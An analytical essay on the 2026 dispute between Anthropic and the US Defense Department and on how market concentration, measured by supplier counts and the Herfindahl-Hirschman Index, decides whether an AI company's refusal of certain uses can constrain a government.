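# How concentrated the frontier AI market must be for a company's refusal to constrain a government

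## What it means for an AI company to refuse a government

A frontier AI model is one at or close to the highest capability available at a given date, and a frontier developer is a company that has built such a model. Most frontier models are large language models, which learn patterns in language by training on enormous datasets. They can answer questions, write software and, if given access to tools, carry out tasks with little direction. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, the US military had four companies' models on its networks early in 2026: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

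All four are private products. A government that wants one has to agree on terms with the seller, which can refuse to supply it at all or supply it but forbid some uses. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and the department turned to Anthropic's rivals. A refusal like this can act as a private check, meaning a limit on what a government can do that comes from a company's choice rather than from law, courts or voters. It works only if the government cannot get a good enough model elsewhere on its own terms, so it matters how few firms share the market.

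### How a developer forbids a use

Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that sellers of technology routinely restrict its use by country, industry or the user's age. AI developers do this through a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids, among other things, designing weapons, tracking people without their consent, and using Claude for battlefield management or predictive policing. The policy binds customers because their contracts refer to it. In its terms for the Vertex cloud platform, Anthropic (2024) incorporated the policy by reference and kept the right to update it, so customers also agreed to future versions. If Anthropic suspects a breach, it may throttle, suspend or end access.

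Anthropic's policy lets it adjust its restrictions in contracts with government customers to suit their mission and legal powers. Under the Pentagon's terms, users could analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations with Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The two bans that later caused the dispute applied throughout.

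Writing a ban into a contract does not give the developer any means of enforcing it. According to the court, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes how the model behaves, safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity in real time, and the usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the real-time layer consisted only of a monitor that could not intervene and whose records Anthropic could not see. People who spoke to Axios disagreed about whether Anthropic could tell how the Pentagon was using its model. The undisputed evidence in court was that Anthropic had no direct view of that use and that the policy was "a purely contractual limit".

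OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the deployment runs only in the cloud and OpenAI operates and updates its own classifiers (programs that flag forbidden content) and keeps security-cleared staff involved. This would give OpenAI some way to notice a breach, though the description is the company's own.

### What an all-lawful-uses clause removes

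In a January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The department also ordered the use of models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

An all-lawful-uses clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, including uses the developer would otherwise prohibit. There can be many such uses where the law is older than the technology. Anthropic made this argument to the Pentagon about surveillance, saying that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. The clause also lets the government's own lawyers decide doubtful cases, at least until someone sues, whereas under a usage policy the developer's interpretation carries some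 weight.

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows use of its system "for all lawful purposes" but bars the system from controlling autonomous weapons on its own wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy" requires human control. Read literally, that bar only restates existing rules. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to those rules as they stood at signing, but the wording it published specifies a dated version only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. An amendment a few days later explicitly barred the deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans. OpenAI also kept control of its safety software, and it says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

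Google gave up more. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays reporting that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes the contract as denying Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Both companies say they share Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The difference is what each can do if the government disagrees about a particular case.

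Civilian agencies have been developing their own contract terms for AI. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs much of the federal government's purchasing, proposed a clause that would have given agencies an "irrevocable" licence for any lawful government purpose, whatever the seller's commercial licence said, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). After industry objected, a June revision limited the government to the purposes of the particular contract, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revision was still a proposal, open for comment until August, but it means that a developer's freedom to refuse may differ from one federal buyer to another.

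### Refusing before, during and after a sale

A developer can decline to sell at all. Anthropic does this by region, and its policy forbids customers from passing on access in violation of its list of supported regions. A government outside the list has built nothing on the model, so it loses only the potential benefits of access.

If a company sells to a government but forbids a few uses, the government still gets most of the benefit, and the dispute is limited to those uses. The government then needs another supplier only for them, unless it decides, as the Pentagon did, not to deal with a restrictive supplier at all.

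A developer can also withdraw after selling to a government. Google did so with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against it, and Google let the contract expire. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over the work. The Next Web puts the contract Google gave up at a few million dollars and Palantir's Maven investment since then at $13 billion. Google's withdrawal did very little to limit the Pentagon's use of AI for drone footage.

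Withdrawal can hurt a customer more than a refusal at the outset, because the customer has had time to become dependent. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call this "withdrawal leverage". They argue that when an institution has built its workflows around one family of models, the mere possibility of losing access changes the bargaining. Their argument is conceptual and not backed by measurements. The amount of leverage also depends on where the model runs, since a developer can more easily stop a service it hosts itself than one on the customer's systems. The district court found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude Gov once it is on the Pentagon's systems.

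A model goes out of date even if nobody can switch it off. The appeals court that later heard the Claude dispute wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In its January strategy, the Pentagon asks for new models within 30 days of their public release. By that standard, a developer that leaves the old model in place and withholds only the next one is refusing something the department says it needs.

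### When a refusal binds

A refusal usually fails because another company takes the contract, as happened with Maven. Only some AI companies could do so, however. A qualified supplier is a developer whose model is capable enough for the intended use and can be deployed where the government needs it in the time available. A willing supplier is a qualified supplier that accepts the use another developer has refused. If there is one willing supplier, the use goes ahead, but the government spends more money, waits longer or gets worse performance.

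The number of willing suppliers can differ sharply from one use to the next. When Axios described the Pentagon's position early in 2026, Claude was the only model available on classified systems, while the other three companies' models were running on unclassified ones. A senior official conceded that replacing Claude on classified systems would be massively disruptive. The dispute hardly mattered for unclassified work because, according to one source, people were going to use the models for PowerPoint slides. xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification, but it would not count as a willing supplier for classified work until Grok was available on classified systems.

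Hegseth, the defense secretary, told Anthropic directly that he "had many other vendors to choose from". Sanders and Schneier (2026) agreed in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*. They argued that the leading models perform about equally well and overtake one another every few months, and that users prefer the best provider's model to a competitor's only about six times in ten. The Pentagon had also deployed dozens of open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so a government with a copy can run them without anyone's permission. The argument is good for general office use. It is weaker for hard or specialised work, because ordinary users' preferences are weak evidence of whether the second-best model can do a demanding military task, and weaker still where only one model has clearance.

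A company's refusal also makes consent more attractive to its rivals, because they can win the business it gives up. Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety* urged Google, OpenAI and xAI to stand with Anthropic rather than "step in and profit".

### The exact question

Whether AI companies can restrain governments is answerable only for a specific government, use, date and set of alternatives. One developer's refusal can stop the use only if no other supplier is willing to support it at that date. If there are two qualified suppliers, the other one must also refuse; if there are six, the other five must.

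It matters which government is refused, because suppliers available to one state may be closed to another. According to Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute think tank, Washington shocked Europe in June 2026 by temporarily placing export controls on Anthropic's frontier models. A European ministry could have lost access that month even if Anthropic had not refused to supply it.

Whether a rival counts as a qualified supplier depends on the date, because capability and clearance change. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so a rival would have qualified only if it could be ready within that time.

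An empty *W* changes little if the government can use an open-weight model, build its own system or go back to human analysts. The government can also prepare for refusals. The January strategy requires programme managers to insist on modular designs so that one component can quickly replace another. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told reporters that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. Wei and Shu propose that buyers test whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. A government that passes this test is harder to constrain by refusal, regardless of market shares.

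### The trouble with few suppliers

Even if fewer suppliers make each refusal stronger, there are two objections to making the market as concentrated as possible in order to restrain governments. These objections support different conclusions.

A firm that a government cannot do without has power over that government, and may use that power for purposes other than restraint. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how developers use their own models internally, warns that governments could come to depend on advanced AI for critical operations, which would give the companies that control it chokepoints and political power. Hegseth made a cruder version of this complaint when he objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding military matters. The complaint has force even for people who do not share his politics. An essay in Tech Policy Press, written from the opposite side, says that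 Americans who think Anthropic's bans protect them from AI surveillance have only its leaders' preferences to rely on, and that those leaders will soon answer to public shareholders. It adds that private bans may reduce the political pressure for real laws. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) argues that dependence on private AI moves policy out of Congress and the civil service and into procurement contracts, where the public has no input.

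The other objection is that a lone supplier is easy to find and worth coercing. Before it excluded Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The district court noted the tension between this threat and calling the same company a security risk. Exclusion is easy when there are other suppliers, whereas compulsion makes most sense when there are none, so a developer that becomes irreplaceable avoids exclusion but is more likely to face compulsion.

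In September 2026, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, a month after the district court had struck down a parallel measure taken under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat. If she is right, punishing one developer makes the next refusal less likely, and counting the companies with private misgivings will overstate how many would act on them.

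An assessment therefore has eight steps. The first is to count the suppliers qualified for the government, use and date in question. The second is to measure how far the refusing developer's model leads the best of the others. The third is to test whether the refuser is pivotal, meaning that the other suppliers together could not meet the government's demand without it. The fourth is to estimate how likely the others are to refuse as well, and the fifth is to estimate what an irreplaceable developer could obtain by bargaining. The sixth is to allow for what the government can do to compel the developer to comply. The seventh is to project the number of suppliers and the lead forward, since new models can change both within months. The eighth is to weigh the restraint on the government against the power that the same concentration gives the company.

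## How the Pentagon replaced Claude in 2026

Before its dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department had contracts with four frontier AI developers. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). In December it unveiled GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model available on it. Officials said then that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

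The department still had only Claude on classified systems, so that was where replacing it would be hardest.

### The break with Anthropic

In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered "any lawful use" terms for all its AI contracts. Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and by mid-February the two sides had been negotiating for months. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official said there was considerable grey area around both categories, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. The official added that the Pentagon might end the partnership, but "there'll have to be an orderly replacement". A source in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) said senior defense officials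 had been frustrated with the company for some time and welcomed a public fight.

The Pentagon gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept its terms, and Anthropic refused on February 26. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who led the negotiations, said law and department policy already barred both uses, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). About an hour before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Shortly after the deadline, Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

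Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would work to ensure a smooth transition and avoid disrupting military operations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*.

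The episode tested a fairly mild form of refusal. Anthropic refused two uses but was willing to keep supplying Claude for the rest, so the department could look for a replacement while Claude still worked. Stopping all service on the day of the deadline, if a developer had the technical means to do it, would have put the department under much more pressure.

### Rivals signed within weeks but took months to arrive

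xAI reached its agreement first. In the last week of February the department cleared Grok for classified use. OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, according to Scientific American. Google signed in April. In about two months, then, all three of Anthropic's rivals had agreements covering classified work.

Analysts who needed a replacement model still had to wait after the Pentagon signed contracts. Sources had already warned that Grok might not be an equivalent substitute, ExecutiveGov noted, and at the end of February Gemini and ChatGPT were available only on unclassified systems. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that on March 17 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products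 then in use in Iran. On June 8, more than three months after OpenAI announced its deal, the department was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

New models were slow to reach even unclassified systems, which have lower security requirements. ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil only on August 31, almost nine months after officials promised them. The department had cleared both for Impact Level 5, its highest authorisation for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. It described the military version of ChatGPT as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

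This wait seems to reflect how long the Pentagon takes to approve and install a new model. The quarrel with Anthropic does not obviously explain it, because the department was on good terms with both OpenAI and xAI. Some of the months the Pentagon spent replacing Claude on classified systems were probably a delay that any new supplier would have faced. Such delays give an established supplier some protection even if its model is no better than the others.

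By October the department had more models to choose from. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the department's models included ones from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). People who build applications on the system choose the model themselves.

### Removing Claude

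On March 6 the department ordered the removal of Claude within 180 days, which put the deadline at September 2.

*Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites CBS News reporting that US forces used Claude in operations connected with Iran after the president's order. The military planned to keep using it there until a replacement arrived, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Capital Brief in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Officials had just called Anthropic a risk to national security, yet they kept its model in one of their most sensitive jobs, which is better evidence of how much the department needed Claude than anything they said about it.

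Organisations that could do without Claude dropped it sooner. Colonel Arlon Smith of the US Marine Corps said on March 20 that the Marines would not use it in Palantir's Maven software, as Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*. An investor in defence start-ups told CNBC that ten of the firm's companies were replacing Claude in their defence work. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by September 1, according to a memo that the trade publication Breaking Defense obtained and TechNews described in *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). Contractors bore part of the cost of the switch, which the Pentagon's own timetable does not include.

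The department as a whole narrowly missed its 180-day deadline. On September 10, eight days after it passed, Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) takes the figure to refer to classified systems. Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or volume of work, and the remaining tenth could have been hard to replace even if it was small in volume.

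On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) describes this in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* as about two months late, but the plan was to finish by the end of August, so the delay was closer to five weeks. Removal took about 213 days from the March 6 order instead of 180.

### The disagreement over Maven

The Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, was the hardest part of the move to judge from outside. It ran many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude, according to a Reuters report cited by The Jerusalem Post. A prompt, the written instruction a model works from, may work well with one model and badly with another, so changing models usually means rewriting the prompts and testing the results again. A former defense official told the BBC that such systems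 are not plug-and-play and that removing a model after integrating it is painful.

Michael said on September 10 that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) reports in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* that several people told the BBC the military was still using Claude at the start of October, including for operations against Iran. They said Claude was sorting satellite images and drone footage and helping to identify possible targets, which is largely what Maven is for.

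The two accounts may be compatible. Palantir could have moved the main workflows by the summer while some units kept older ones running, or Claude could have remained in another system that handled the same kind of imagery. If the accounts do conflict, it is hard to tell which is right. The BBC's sources were unnamed, while Michael was speaking for a department that was in court with Anthropic and had an interest in showing that it no longer needed the company. Sankar's later statement that Claude had "already been replaced" does not help, because he made it on October 11, after the date the BBC's sources gave for the end of its use.

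The answer affects how much protection deep integration gives a supplier. "Months ago" suggests July at the latest, and the department was still testing replacements in early June. By Michael's account, it probably took three to four months after the March order to replace Claude in the system where it was most deeply embedded, compared with about seven months by the other account.

### How good the replacements were

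Officials who publicly discussed the new models said they were at least as good as Claude. Michael told reporters that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and that they found Grok much faster than either. Sankar said the replacement did not affect operations.

Both had reasons to say so. Michael had led the negotiations that failed. Sankar's company sells the platform on which customers switch between models, and he told the same interviewer that the ability to switch was driving its commercial growth. Michael also compared newer versions of ChatGPT with Claude without specifying how old that version of Claude was. The department had been planning to remove Claude since February, and if it had stopped installing new versions by then, users were comparing a current model with an old one. That would show that the department ended up with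 a better tool than it had in the spring, which matters to the department, but not that ChatGPT was better than the version of Claude it could have had.

An anonymous official at a defence conference in September made the opposite comparison. The official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that 20 minutes with it there does the work of four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to the limits of GenAI.mil rather than to the loss of Claude. GenAI.mil offered no way to connect the models to other software, and the official could not build agents on it (programs that carry out tasks using a model) or use it inside an email inbox. Claude would presumably have had the same restrictions on GenAI.mil, so the comparison reflects the department's computer systems more than its choice of supplier.

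吳 reports that some analysts worried that replacing a mature technology could set back what the military had learned from using it and make the military less flexible. This is plausible because people who have worked with a model for a year know where it makes mistakes, and they have to find this out again with a new one. But no published test compares the department's work before and after the switch, so the size of any such setback is unknown.

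Having some capable model probably mattered far more to the Pentagon than having the best one. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At 40 hours a week each, that is a drop from 4,000 working hours to four. The figures come from a company that sells the software, and may overstate the savings. Even so, the Pentagon would have lost far more by going back to human planners than by using a slightly worse model, and it never faced that larger loss for long because Claude had three rivals.

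Michael said that, even without the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", Claude. If a supplier failed to keep up with the frontier, he said, troops would be left with an inferior tool. Since the lead changes every month or perhaps every week, the "number one idea is to get multiple models". Another official promised Vincent an architecture that would prevent "AI vendor lock".

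The department had been moving toward using several AI developers before its quarrel with Anthropic, as the four contracts of 2025 and the plans for GenAI.mil show. The quarrel gave it a reason to use several on classified systems too, which it had not done before. A developer that refused the department in late 2026 would be one of several on those systems, so its refusal would have much less effect than Anthropic's could have had in February.

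### What the refusal cost, and whether it stopped anything

Most of the seven months of work, and the disruption to contractors, came from the government's decision to punish Anthropic's refusal rather than from the refusal itself. Anthropic was still offering Claude for everything except two uses. The department could have kept Claude for the permitted work and bought Grok or ChatGPT for the other two uses, which would have meant moving very little. Instead, it removed Claude everywhere. Neither Michael nor Sankar estimated the cost of that decision.

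The department was never without a model during those months, because it kept using Claude in operations until it had a replacement. The switch therefore mainly took up the time of the staff and contractors who had to test new models and rebuild workflows. Its effect on performance is harder to establish. If Michael's users are typical, the new models were at least as good as Claude by September. In March, switching would have reduced performance a lot, judging by how long the military kept Claude in the Iran campaign.

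If the department had wanted to start one of the forbidden uses on February 27, it would have needed another model only for that project, a much smaller job than replacing Claude everywhere. On unclassified systems, where Gemini was already running, the wait could have been short if Google agreed to the use. On classified systems, the department would have had to wait until Grok or ChatGPT worked well enough for the task. That could have taken weeks for a simple project with priority. A demanding project could have had to wait into the summer, when the department was still testing replacements, but the wait would have been at most seven months.

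Anthropic's bans are not publicly known to have stopped any surveillance or weapons project, but such a project would probably be secret, so this is weak evidence that none existed. If Michael was right that law and policy already forbade both uses, the refusal had nothing to prevent, and the argument was about who would decide unclear cases. Even if he was wrong, the department had willing suppliers within hours and working replacements within months, so the refusal could delay a banned use on classified systems but was unlikely to stop it permanently.

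Anthropic's refusal may have indirectly affected what the Pentagon's other suppliers would allow. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hurried to add limits on surveillance after its chief executive, Sam Altman, came under heavy pressure from inside the company and from the public. Anthropic's stand had made those limits a public issue. To the extent that the amended contract restrains the department, the refusal deserves some of the credit, though it worked by embarrassing a competitor and not by depriving the government of a model.

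## Counting the developers a government could turn to

How concentrated a market is depends on which companies are counted in it. When a company refuses a government, the companies that matter are those whose models that government could use instead for the disputed purpose. That market is much smaller than the AI industry.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) gives the general rule that a concentration figure is informative if the market's boundary falls where customers find it hard to substitute, and misleading if the boundary is too wide. A government may be unable to switch to another model because that model is too weak for the job, comes from a country the government will not buy from, or is not available in time on the network where staff do the work.

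### Who is left after three filters

The count starts with every developer near the frontier, so it depends on how near a developer has to be. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, say that the market for frontier systems has only "three—maybe three and a half" players. They count only companies at the "bleeding edge": OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind "and maybe xAI", which is presumably the half. They leave out Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, whose models, they say, would have been at the edge if released six months earlier.

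The capability filter removes developers whose models are too weak for the use. For a use that only the newest models can do, Goldstein and Salib's short list is the right starting point. If the leading models could already do the work six months ago, the count should also include developers that are six months behind. The US military was using Claude in operations connected with Iran in March 2026. By December, a developer six months behind would have passed the level those operations needed in March, if the six-month figure holds for that kind of work.

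The country filter removes developers that the government will not buy from and developers whose own governments will not let them sell to it. For the Pentagon, it removes DeepSeek and Qwen. When the department announced its classified AI agreements in May, it promised a range of products "from across the resilient American technology stack", and every company it named was American. A ministry in another country might accept a Chinese model and lose access to an American one through export controls, so its list could be entirely different.

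The deployment filter removes developers whose models the government cannot get running on the right network before it needs them. Announcements are a poor guide to when a model will be available. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9 that ChatGPT was coming to the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. In mid-June the company expected to launch it in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). ChatGPT arrived on August 31, 203 days after the announcement, following what Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes as months of security testing. The portal's network has lower security requirements than the classified ones. Someone who relied on the February announcement to count ChatGPT as available within 180 days would have been wrong.

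Recording the count after each filter helps show what caused a shortage, which affects how long it lasts. A government that is short of cleared suppliers can clear more, and one that has barred foreign models can allow them. If only one developer in the world has a good enough model, the government can do little except wait or build its own. A refusal therefore constrains a government for longer when the capability filter caused the shortage than when the deployment filter did.

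### From a count to an index

Economists usually summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares in per cent. It is close to zero in a market of many small firms and 10,000 in a market with one. The Justice Department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent:

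30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the numbers-equivalent, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. Here it is 10,000 / 2,600, or about 3.8, which is slightly below four because the firms are not the same size.

When judging mergers, US antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800, according to the Justice Department's *Guideline 1*. That corresponds to about 5.6 equal firms, so a market of five equal firms (2,000) is above the threshold and a market of six (1,667) is below it. The agencies used the same threshold from 1982 until 2010, when they raised it to 2,500, and they returned to 1,800 in 2023. A market of five equal firms therefore did not count as highly concentrated between 2010 and 2023.

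The threshold is also meant for a different purpose, which is to help the agencies judge whether a merger would weaken competition, for example by making it easier for the remaining firms to coordinate. A government facing a refusal wants to know whether anyone else will sell. Two equal suppliers give an HHI of 5,000, nearly three times the threshold, yet neither can stop a use that the other is willing to support. Six equal suppliers would be under the threshold, but if all six refused, the government would have nobody to buy from.

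Shares are also hard to find, since no public source shows how the Pentagon divides its use among models. Under the guidelines, the agencies may count the significant competitors when shares are difficult to measure. The same approach works here if every qualified supplier gets equal weight. The HHI is then 10,000 divided by the number of suppliers, so its only advantage over the count is that it can be compared with figures for other markets.

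### Why published figures for the model market disagree

Akimitsu calculated the HHI for AI models in three ways, using data available in July 2026. The usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. The release figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable and frontier models.

| What Akimitsu measured | Period | HHI | Numbers-equivalent |
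|---|---|---|---|
| Usage, by provider | 20 July 2026 | about 1,150 | 8.7 providers |
| Models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 developers |
| Models released, by developer's country | January to July 2026 | about 5,539 | 1.8 countries |

The index for developers is the lowest because it counts releases, whether or not anyone uses them. A laboratory's only release in 2025 adds as much to the total as any one of Google's. Usage is more concentrated because customers favour some models over others, though on OpenRouter the largest provider had only 19 per cent of the traffic and no other reached 16 per cent. Akimitsu pooled the smallest providers and did not square their combined share, so the true figure is somewhat higher than 1,150.

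The index by country is so much higher because it treats all the developers in a country as one firm. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones released 68. Those shares, 48 and 41 per cent, give an HHI of at least 4,040, and the remaining 17 models could add only about 100. The rise to 5,539 is based on only 23 models released in the first seven months of 2026. Akimitsu calls that figure provisional, and the 2025 one is safer to use. In both years, two countries account for nearly all the models.

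None of these numbers describes the Pentagon's choices. About 66 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter in July went to Chinese open-weight models, which the country filter removes, and about 33 per cent went to American developers. An American developer with 10 per cent of all traffic has about 30 per cent of the American traffic, so removing the Chinese models raises its contribution to the index from 100 to about 900. Akimitsu concludes that the model market is competitive among firms and that the serious concentration is further up the supply chain, in chips and minerals. That may be right for a business choosing among models on price, but a defence ministry can choose from far fewer of them.

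A deeper problem with usage shares is that they show who customers buy from now, while the effect of a refusal depends on who else could supply them. An index of usage on the Pentagon's classified systems at the end of February 2026 would have given Claude 100 per cent, but by September the department had moved about 90 per cent of the work to Claude's rivals. Such an index cannot distinguish a supplier that has no competitors from one whose competitors are waiting for clearance. OpenRouter's figures overstate the alternatives instead, because a developer can have plenty of traffic there and no prospect of running on a classified network.

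### The Pentagon's suppliers in February 2026

In February, four frontier developers held Defense Department contracts: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Weighting them equally gives an HHI of 2,500. Goldstein and Salib list the same four companies, so neither the capability filter nor the country filter removed a frontier developer that the Pentagon had under contract.

Anthropic was the only developer that passed the deployment filter for classified systems, so the market for classified work that had to start immediately had one supplier and an HHI of 10,000.

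Without Claude, the three other models available for unclassified work give an HHI of 3,333. That figure understates the concentration ordinary staff faced, because only Gemini was on GenAI.mil at the time. The other two were presumably running in smaller pilot projects. Ordinary staff therefore had one chatbot to choose from that week, as did analysts on classified networks, although it was a different one.

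The department's position in February was much better if it could wait six months. According to Emil Michael, Maven users had tried both ChatGPT and Grok by September 10, so at least two alternatives had become usable on classified work within about 195 days of the February deadline. Gemini was probably a third, since the department was testing Google's models on classified work by June. Including Claude, that makes three or four suppliers, with an HHI between 2,500 and 3,333.

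So on the same day, for the same government and kind of work, the HHI was 10,000 if the need was immediate and about 3,000 if it was six months away. The second figure was uncertain in February, when there were already doubts about whether Grok was an equivalent substitute. But Axios reported that the department was already negotiating with all three of Claude's rivals to bring them onto classified systems, and that a senior official was confident that the two that had not yet accepted "all lawful use" terms would do so. Anyone who looked beyond current usage would have expected Anthropic's position to weaken.

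### The Pentagon's suppliers in December 2026

The department's most recent published list of vendors for classified work appears to date from May 1. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the department announced seven companies that morning (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services) and added Oracle a few hours later. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, still listed the same eight companies in July.

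The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* calls all of them "leading frontier artificial intelligence companies". Eight equal suppliers would give an HHI of 1,250, well under the antitrust threshold, and a refusal by any one of them would not seem to constrain the Pentagon.

This count is far too high, because the companies do different things. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle are included mainly as cloud companies, which provide the computers that models run on. Amazon and Microsoft also develop models, but Goldstein and Salib do not place either at the frontier. If a cloud company offers OpenAI's model, counting both companies means counting the same model twice, and a refusal by OpenAI could make the model unavailable from either. Nvidia is mainly a chip designer, though it also publishes the open-weight Nemotron models. DW describes Reflection as a start-up making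 open-source AI. SpaceX belongs in the count only because it now includes xAI.

That leaves three frontier developers: OpenAI, Google and xAI. The HHI is 3,333, well above the 1,800 mark. If Nemotron and Reflection's models are good enough for the use in question, there are five suppliers and the HHI is 2,000. Both figures assume that every company on the list can deliver. The department announced agreements to deploy products on its classified networks, but an agreement doesn't show that a product is in use. ChatGPT and Grok had certainly arrived by September, and in October Palantir's chief technology officer named Google's models and Nemotron among those the department could use. There is less evidence that Reflection can deliver, so four suppliers, or an HHI of 2,500, may be a fairer count for undemanding work.

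For classified work that needs a frontier model immediately, the number of suppliers rose from one in February to three in December. The market is still highly concentrated by the antitrust standard, but if OpenAI refused a use now, it would stop the Pentagon only if Google and xAI also refused. Where Nemotron is good enough, the Pentagon could proceed even if all three refused, because Nvidia cannot take back a model that the Pentagon already has a copy of.

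The December count leaves out Anthropic, even though its models are among the best available and the Pentagon has more experience with Claude than with any of the others. The government chose to exclude the company by designating it a supply-chain risk. In October, 17 former officials urged the appeals court to reconsider its decision upholding that designation, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, in the trade publication DefenseScoop). If the court reversed itself or the department withdrew the designation, the count could rise from three to four without anyone building a new model, although Claude would first have to be reinstalled.

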